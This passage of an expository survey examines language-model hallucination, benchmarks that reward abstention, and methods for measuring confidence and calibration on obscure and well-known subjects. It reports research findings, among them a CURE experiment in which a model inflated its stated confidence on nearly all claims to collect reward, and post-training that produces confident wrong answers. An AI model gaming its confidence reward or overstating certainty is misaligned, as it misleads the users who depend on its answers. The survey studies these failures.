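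With a penalty of 3, the ten invented claims about the Pequonnock River in the first section would score 6 − 12 = −6, while the five with 90% confidence alone would score 4 − 3 = 1. With a penalty of 1, a model following the rule would also include the five claims with 60% confidence. Only two of those five are right, so including them would lower the score from 3 to 2. The rule works reliably only when the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

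### Objections to the argument

Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a model can often infer a river's continent from its tributaries, so it will get some facts right that it never saw. The singleton formula doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the answer to each question is random and independent of the others. The more general formula does, but it gives a lower minimum error rate when patterns help the model tell true statements from false ones.

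*Innovation* (2026) examines an assumption in Kalai and Vempala's earlier result. Their basic formula guarantees nothing once the training collection is large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out, which might suggest that more data could eliminate the problem. Kalai and Vempala avoided this limit by assuming, roughly, that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. The objection to this assumption resembles the one about patterns, because a model with good reason to favour some unseen statements would make fewer errors.

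A more serious difficulty is that both formulas describe base models, while people use models that have had further training. The argument that scoring keeps these further-trained models guessing rests on reasoning about incentives and the survey of ten tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers may also have other reasons to favour guesses. For instance, if the people who rate answers prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance, changing the tests wouldn't remove that pressure.

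Public tests can't fully explain the guessing either, because developers that faced the same tests produced very different models. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer to 26% of the difficult questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Kalai and colleagues may still be right that popular tests discourage models from declining to answer, but Anthropic evidently found it worthwhile to train a model that often declines, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure.

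Penalizing wrong answers also helps only if a model tends to be less confident in them than in its right answers. A model that is 60% confident in everything would answer every question under a penalty of 1 and none under a penalty of 3. One training method that Amatya and colleagues retested produced a model that declined almost every question. The next section covers whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how post-training affects it.

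### A switch for familiar names

Incentives don't explain the internal process that leads a model to answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs that a name is familiar to a model, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared which features became active when the models read the names of sports players, films, cities and songs.

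Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. The same features worked across all four kinds of subject. To test whether the features affected the answers, the researchers artificially strengthened them. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about familiar subjects, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found these features using the base model, so the later training apparently used a signal that was already there.

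Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining are active by default when a user asks a question, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "basketball". It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

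These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answers. But they were done on a few models that are now old, using questions with short answers. Lindsey and colleagues also relied on a simplified replacement for parts of the model, and said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Are half-familiar subjects the riskiest?

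A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he had not written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, although it couldn't recall a paper of his. If this happens often, models may give more wrong answers about half-familiar subjects than about unfamiliar ones.

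The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea.

| Subject | Questions answered, out of 100 | Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 98 | 5% | 5 |
| Half-familiar | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Someone who asks a model 100 questions of each kind will get by far the most wrong answers about half-familiar subjects. But when the model does answer, it is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Which subjects are riskiest therefore depends on whether risk means the chance of receiving a false answer or the chance that a given answer is false.

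GPT-4's results in *Head-to-Tail* differ in the same way. It declined to answer more often on obscure subjects than on prominent ones, so it gave fewer wrong answers about them, but a larger share of the answers it did give were wrong. These results don't test the mechanism, because the researchers sorted subjects by prominence, not by whether the model recognised them.

Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the subjects in between, which matter most here. A direct test would first measure how strongly the familiarity features respond to each name, then ask about facts of varying obscurity. If the prediction is right, the model should give more wrong answers about facts it lacks when those features respond strongly to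 the name. The test would also need to include newer models, because developers may have trained them to check for the fact itself as well as the name.

### How researchers measure abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that rewards models for admitting ignorance. The researchers, who work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including areas of law, health and software. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

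Models answer without looking anything up and are told to say so if they don't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then sorts the answers into four groups: correct, partially correct, wrong and no attempt. For example, if the correct heating value of coke is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong and "I'm not certain" is no attempt. An admission of ignorance counts as no attempt even if the model also lists possible answers and one of them is right.

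Three measures follow from these groups:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. But the instructions include neither the penalty nor the threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following them reasonably, yet it scores lower than one that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem by stating the threshold.

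A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original comparison. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Very small models can still have low hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, a model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If the "1.7B" in its name means 1.7 billion parameters, it is much smaller than the leading models and probably knows very little.

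The test has short answers and doesn't sort its questions by how well known their subjects are. It therefore can't show whether models decline more often as subjects become more obscure, or whether they leave doubtful claims out of longer explanations.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at 4.8. The next table compares three models from that time with two from late 2026. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from each model's accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score. The last column shows correct answers as a share of correct and wrong answers combined, ignoring partially correct ones.

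| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |

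The hallucination rate describes what a model does with the questions it can't answer correctly, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the answers it gives are more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the two models were right about equally often when they answered. Haiku knew much less, but it kept its number of wrong answers down by declining many more questions. The last column shows how often a model was right when it gave an answer.

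According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best net score on the original questions had risen from 4.8 to 44 by autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Claude 4.1 Opus mainly by knowing more. Its accuracy was 31 points higher, but it was much less willing to decline, and its hallucination rate was 73%, up from 48%. Some of that rise may be because, as a model learns the answers to easier questions, the ones it still gets wrong are those where it has a plausible but mistaken answer.

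A model can become slightly more willing to guess without changing its net score, because the extra right answers can offset the extra wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Both models have a net score of about 43. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would score about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4, so the newer model would be slightly worse for someone who needed 75% confidence.

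The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores are not directly comparable with those from the previous version. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions are unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy and net score of 67. These figures are for Anthropic's default service, which sends some requests flagged by its safety filters to another Claude model, so a few of the answers may not be Fable's.

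Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 12% wrong answers, which leaves 9% partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines or gives a partial one. But it now gets so many questions right that only about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

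The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 gave correct answers to another 1% of the questions in place of partial or missing ones, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight as the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, but the rise in the hallucination rate would still slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy.

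Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%. Its accuracy isn't in the headline results, but its net score is outside the top three and so is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits its accuracy to about 65%, so it left at least a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. When it answers, it is right 98% of the time if its accuracy is 65%, and 94% of the time if its accuracy is 40%. That share would be below Fable 5.2's 87% only if its accuracy were under about 21%.

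Which of the two models is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers and has the better net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer instead cancelled nine right ones, a penalty that suits someone who needs 90% confidence, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than if it declined every question. Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 with the same penalty if its accuracy were 40%. These scores assume that both models would behave the same way under the heavier penalty. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, a change that Kalai and colleagues propose.

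## Does a model's confidence show which claims are wrong?

Leaving out low-confidence claims makes an explanation more accurate only if the model tends to be less confident in wrong claims than in correct ones, which is called discrimination. A reader who wants to act on a figure such as 80% also needs calibration, meaning that about 80% of the claims given that figure are correct. Researchers estimate a model's confidence from three sources: its own words or numbers, the agreement among its repeated answers, and signals from inside the model.

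### Words, repeated answers and internal signals

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It gives a percentage with its answer, or uses words such as "probably", which researchers convert to a number. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but small models do it badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

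Repeated answers are another source. Models usually pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so asking a question again can produce a different answer. If the answers keep changing, the model probably doesn't know. Comparing their wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "just under 17 miles" and "about 27 kilometres" are the same length. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Suppose that a model answers "How long is the Pequonnock River?" ten times:

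| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| about 17 miles | 5 | 0.5 |
| about 12 miles | 3 | 0.3 |
| about 25 miles | 2 | 0.2 |

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.5 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have 3.3 bits. The entropy depends on how close two lengths must be to count as the same answer. A model that answers "25 miles" every time scores 0, so semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently.

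Inside the model, the easiest signal to read is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. A probe uses the model's internal state. Researchers record this state for thousands of answers, grade the answers, and train a small classifier to separate right from wrong. The simplest kind computes:

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state as a list of numbers, w and b are values learned from the graded answers, and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function.

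| Signal | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | only the model's text | a few extra tokens |
| Agreement among answers | repeated answers and a way to compare their meanings | ten answers cost about ten times as much as one |
| Token probability | the probabilities, which many commercial services withhold | almost nothing |
| Probe | the model's internal state and graded answers | training once, then very little |

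*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several of these signals on PopQA, the question set about popular and obscure subjects from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. The figures are averages over several models.

| Signal | ECE, chat models | AUROC, chat models | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Token probability | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
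| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

Stated confidence was the worst calibrated and the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Token probabilities were also poorly calibrated, but they ranked answers much more reliably. The probe was trained on graded answers, which partly explains its better calibration.

A model may therefore contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a possible reason, citing a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in perpendicular directions. If so, one signal can change without affecting the other.

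### One score for a whole explanation

All of these methods were easier to develop for short answers, which are either right or wrong. An explanation usually contains both right and wrong claims. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) gives the example of an answer with nine claims, where only the price, $1,699, is wrong. A confidence score of 89% for the whole answer would match the share of correct claims, but it wouldn't show the reader that the price is wrong.

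Such scores can be perfectly calibrated, like the uniform 60% confidence in the first section, without helping anyone find the wrong claims. It may also be unclear whether a score of 80% means an 80% chance that the explanation contains no errors or that 80% of its claims are expected to be right, which is a much weaker assurance.

Scoring each claim avoids both problems but introduces others. A low token probability may only reflect a choice of words. For example, a model describing where the Pequonnock ends might split its probability between "the sea" and "Bridgeport Harbor", although both are right. The method in *Kernel Token Contradiction* therefore checks whether the likely alternatives contradict each other.

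Agreement among repeated explanations is more expensive to measure. *IUQ* (2026) gives the basic formula:

agreement on a claim = number of repeated explanations that support it ÷ number of repeated explanations

Comparing one of GPT-5's 28-claim descriptions of a river with ten more would take about 280 checks, in addition to generating the ten extra descriptions. The formula also counts leaving a claim out as disagreeing with it, so minor but accurate details can look like errors. If only two of the ten descriptions mention that the lowest stretch of the Pequonnock is tidal, that claim scores 0.2, even though it is true and the other eight don't contradict it.

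Probes can work while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that classify each entity in an explanation, such as a person or place, as supported or invented. The researchers trained them on about 25,000 graded answers, which account for most of the method's cost. These probes may still miss an error that involves only real entities, such as a false account of why engineers dug a canal.

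### Training a model to score its own claims

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. In one version, a copy of the model graded each sentence against search results during training. The main part of the reward was proportional to this quantity, plus a constant:

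f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

f is the accuracy of the sentence and c is the model's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a wrong sentence, the formula gives −0.92 at 60% confidence and −2.30 at 90%. For a right one, it gives −0.51 and −0.11. A model that exaggerates its confidence gains a little when it is right but loses much more when it is wrong. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly 70%.

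The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B on biographies, graded by GPT-4o. The rank correlation is 1 if ordering the sentences by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. LUQ is a method based on repeated answers.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
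| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVEC | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

Training made the stated scores far more informative. But LoVEC ranked the sentences only about as well as LUQ did, so its main advantage over LUQ was better calibration, and relabelling LUQ's scores might remove much of that. LoVEC's speed is a clearer advantage. It was about 20 times faster in one test because it wrote each answer only once. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so repeated answers contained some information that the stated scores lacked.

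Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used confidence to decide which claims to include in an explanation. Their method, CURE, trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each. The model then writes the explanation from the claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold raises accuracy but leaves out more facts.

CURE trains calibration and accuracy separately. A larger model first corrects the confidence a smaller model attaches to its claims, and the smaller model learns to prefer the corrected version. A later stage rewards accurate claims but ignores the tokens that express confidence. When Liu and Wang tried rewarding both at once, about 95% of the confidence scores rose above 0.9, because as the model became more accurate, it could earn most of the reward by expressing high confidence in everything.

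| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims right, original | Claims right, CURE | AUROC, original | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 45.7% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Training improved accuracy much more than it improved the model's ability to tell right claims from wrong ones. Even after training, a right claim had higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. On biographies, calibration worsened, with the expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence, but uniform confidence couldn't produce its AUROC of 0.69. Its confidence came from token probabilities, which were evidently at least as informative on biographies as CURE's stated scores.

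The grader may also have affected both the training and the results. Liu and Wang used VeriScore, which tends to be too strict. Some of CURE's apparent errors may therefore be true claims, and training on such verdicts could lower a model's confidence in claims that are true. This could be a particular problem for obscure subjects. When the web has little evidence about a fact, training might lower the model's confidence in it even if the model has learned the fact correctly.

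### Good calibration with weak discrimination

Training is impossible for people who can use a model only through a commercial service. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, developed a method that can work with the model's text alone. A second model extracts the claims, and each claim then gets a score:

confidence = α × agreement among repeated answers + (1 − α) × the model's assessment of the claim

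The researchers chose α for some models using a separate set of questions. They also tested relabelling the scores to match observed accuracy. When a model's token probabilities were available, they used those instead of a stated assessment.

For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, α was 1, so the score depended only on agreement. The score was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.090 for ordinary token probabilities. But it was worse at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for token probabilities.

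GPT-4o's confidence was unreliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions and false premises. Its ECE rose to 0.41 and its AUROC fell to 0.37, so wrong claims usually received higher confidence than right ones. A method that looked for contradictions by asking further questions had a much lower ECE, 0.11, but its AUROC was only 0.41.

LoVEC and CURE have been demonstrated only on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Abbasli and colleagues included larger models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1), but these are now old. Both of the group's tests also used fairly short answers, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works on a long explanation of an obscure subject.

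### Does confidence fall when the subject is obscure?

A model could remain calibrated on obscure subjects by lowering its confidence as its accuracy fell. The available evidence on stated confidence suggests that models may not do this, although it comes from recommendations, not explanations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares models' confidence in product recommendations with how often the products appeared in a catalogue. The share of recommended Amazon items that were in the catalogue fell from 52% in the most popular quarter to 28% in the least popular for a Mistral model, and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model, but average confidence hardly changed. The expected calibration error for the least popular items was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.35 for Claude.

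Using this confidence to remove doubtful recommendations barely reduced the share of invented products. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, the median reduction was 0.02 percentage points, and in 18 of them the share rose.

The popularity of the answer can matter as well as the popularity of the subject. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with average confidence of 54% to 59%, whether they chose an obscure option or a popular one. But they were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure option and 3% of the time when they chose a popular one. The size of this drop probably depends on which options the researchers offered, but the similar confidence suggests that familiarity with an option made the models more confident in it even when it was wrong.

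In *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players were more popular than the right ones. Asked who directed a film, for example, a model might name a better-known director or the film's producer. Wrong answers about films and songs also tended to have higher token probabilities when Wikipedia articles often mentioned the subject and the answer together. This tendency was no weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family.

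### Errors that resemble knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates associated errors, which are based on real associations, from unassociated errors, which are not. For example, many texts mention Barack Obama and Chicago together, so a model may make an associated error by giving Chicago as his birthplace. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may make an unassociated error by naming a plausible city, such as Portland, as hers.

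They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify each error, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produced its answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They classified the error as associated if the change was greater than the average change for correct answers. The table gives Llama's results for the least and most popular people, based on Wikipedia page views.

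| Llama 3 8B | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. About 1% of errors about the least popular people drew on a real association (1 ÷ 95), compared with about 29% of errors about the most popular people (14 ÷ 48).

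Associated errors looked much like correct recall inside the model. The person's name produced a similarly strong internal signal, and information flowed from the name to the answer in a similar way. Unassociated errors had a weaker signal, and the model spread its probability over more possible answers. As a result, every method was better at detecting unassociated errors.

| AUROC for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
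|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Best probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the groups. An associated error had to depend on the person's name more than the average correct answer did, so a signal that measures this dependence could hardly separate these errors from correct answers. A less strict definition might have made the difference smaller. But agreement among repeated answers, which doesn't measure this dependence directly, was also much worse at detecting associated errors.

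These results suggest that token probabilities may discriminate better on obscure subjects than on famous ones. If each kind of error is equally detectable at every level of popularity, the overall AUROC would be:

least popular: 0.99 × 0.86 + 0.01 × 0.49 ≈ 0.86

most popular: 0.71 × 0.86 + 0.29 × 0.49 ≈ 0.75

This means a program that ranks answers about obscure people by confidence would be better at separating the few right ones from the rest. The answers themselves are no more reliable, since 95% of them were wrong.

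Training a model to decline questions has the same limitation. After Llama was trained to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, and about 30% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

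Data on how often a subject and an answer appear together may help with some associated errors. Ni and colleagues combined models' token probabilities with the popularity of the subject and answer and the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25, and ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.05. The method needs a distinct answer whose mentions can be counted, so it would be hard to apply to a claim about why something happened.

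### How later training changes confidence

Cheang and colleagues used base models, which tend to be better calibrated than the chat models people use. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters by sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. When 70% of a model's answers agreed, for example, those answers were right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to know much to be well calibrated, though later training could leave it poorly calibrated.

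In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues reported how often this produces confident errors. They compared the base and chat versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong confident answers.

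| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. This overstates how much reliability fell, because the chat models also gave many more confident right answers. Still, if the probabilities are calibrated, at least 95% of confident answers should be right. All five base models met that standard, and none of the chat models did.

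Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format, which surrounds each question with extra markers and may lead the model to write its answer differently. When Huang and colleagues removed this format from three chat models, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support that for every model. Without the format, about 51% of the additional errors remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. These percentages are rough because the counts differ from those in the main comparison.

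A common form of later training helps explain the change in the weights. Developers train a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The standard formula keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two, however wide it already is. Training can therefore make the model more certain of the preferred answer even if it has not learned whether either answer is true. Huang and colleagues limited the gap when the original model was uncertain. After one pass through the training data, this produced about 2% to 11% fewer confident errors than the standard method. After eight passes, which made the standard method's overconfidence worse, it produced 35% fewer.

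Changing the training targets can also improve calibration. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), training on example conversations made several open models overconfident, whichever examples the developers used. Label smoothing, which gives a small part of the target probability to tokens other than the expected one, reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead proposes rewarding a model when its right answers agree with its other answers and its wrong ones don't, so that agreement better indicates accuracy.

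Later training may also damage discrimination. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for chat models. When they repeated questions that had produced confident errors, 68% led to the same wrong answer each time. But *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also using PopQA, found that token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.83 for chat models. Chat models' token probabilities may therefore still help reveal errors even when their repeated answers vary too little to do so.

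Confident errors on PopQA were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. This is broadly consistent with the idea that half-familiar subjects are the riskiest, but the range is so wide that it is weak evidence. The base models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects, while the chat models sometimes gave invented answers probabilities close to 100%. Later training may therefore make low probability a less reliable sign of errors about obscure subjects.

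### Are frontier models better calibrated?

Outsiders can't access the internal states of most frontier models, so recent tests rely on stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial reasoning, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, which scored 0.367.

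Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a model can score well even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones especially well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given every answer 82.7% confidence, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. Varying its confidence improved its score by 28%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time. Uniform confidence would have given the volunteer 0.208, so varying it improved the score by about half. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison suggests that a person and a model with similar Brier scores can differ greatly in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

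Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), Sánchez asked models to read values from charts and answer questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% but was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also stated 98% and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and being right 97% of the time. These averages don't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

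Public rankings may give developers little reason to improve calibration. Scale Labs calculates a calibration error from models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, but ranks the models by accuracy.

None of these tests compares well-known subjects with obscure ones or checks the claims in a long explanation, so they don't show whether a frontier model lowers its stated confidence enough when it has little knowledge of a subject. A later result gives some reason to doubt that it does, although the result concerns problem-solving, not recall. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them. Its Brier score was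 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by estimating 10% for every problem.

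## What goes wrong when the topic is well known?

A model usually has more facts to draw on when a topic is well known, but to explain the topic well it must also report real disagreements, state the limits of findings, apply concepts correctly and give the right reasons. Models often fail at these tasks even on well-known topics, and more writing about a topic doesn't always help.

### Giving one account when sources disagree

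Sources can disagree about basic facts even for very famous people. Some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a 1,094-question test, ElephantBench, to find out whether models know both versions of such facts.

The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. One language model looked for pairs of pages that disagreed about a detail, and another turned the disagreements into questions. A question stayed in the test only if a web search found independent support for each version and human reviewers approved it. This method favours facts with little coverage, but many of the subjects are famous, including Marilyn Monroe, Frederick Douglass and Benazir Bhutto.

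The models answered closed-book. They were told to state every version they remembered if reputable sources differed, so they had no reason to give only one for brevity. The table shows six of the 32 models.

| Model | Both versions | Only one version | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 50% | 5% |
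| Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2% | 17% | 81% |

Kimi K3, an open model, did best. Like the other leading models, it almost always gave at least one version, but nearly half the time it gave only one. Model size helped less with completeness than with basic knowledge. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, the share of failed answers fell by 73 percentage points, while the share of one-sided answers rose by 42 points and the share of complete answers by 31.

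A one-sided answer is not always bad, because some of the disagreements come from mistakes or loose wording. One report gave 78 votes in favour of New Zealand's marriage bill at its first reading, while another gave 80, and Pan and colleagues describe the case as a corrected count. No model gave both numbers, but a reader hardly needs the outdated one. The researchers acknowledge that some versions may reflect errors in the sources. For deaths from the 1918 flu, where the uncertainty is real and well known, almost every model gave both 50 million and 100 million as estimates. The 1,094 questions also come from only about 400 separate disagreements, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

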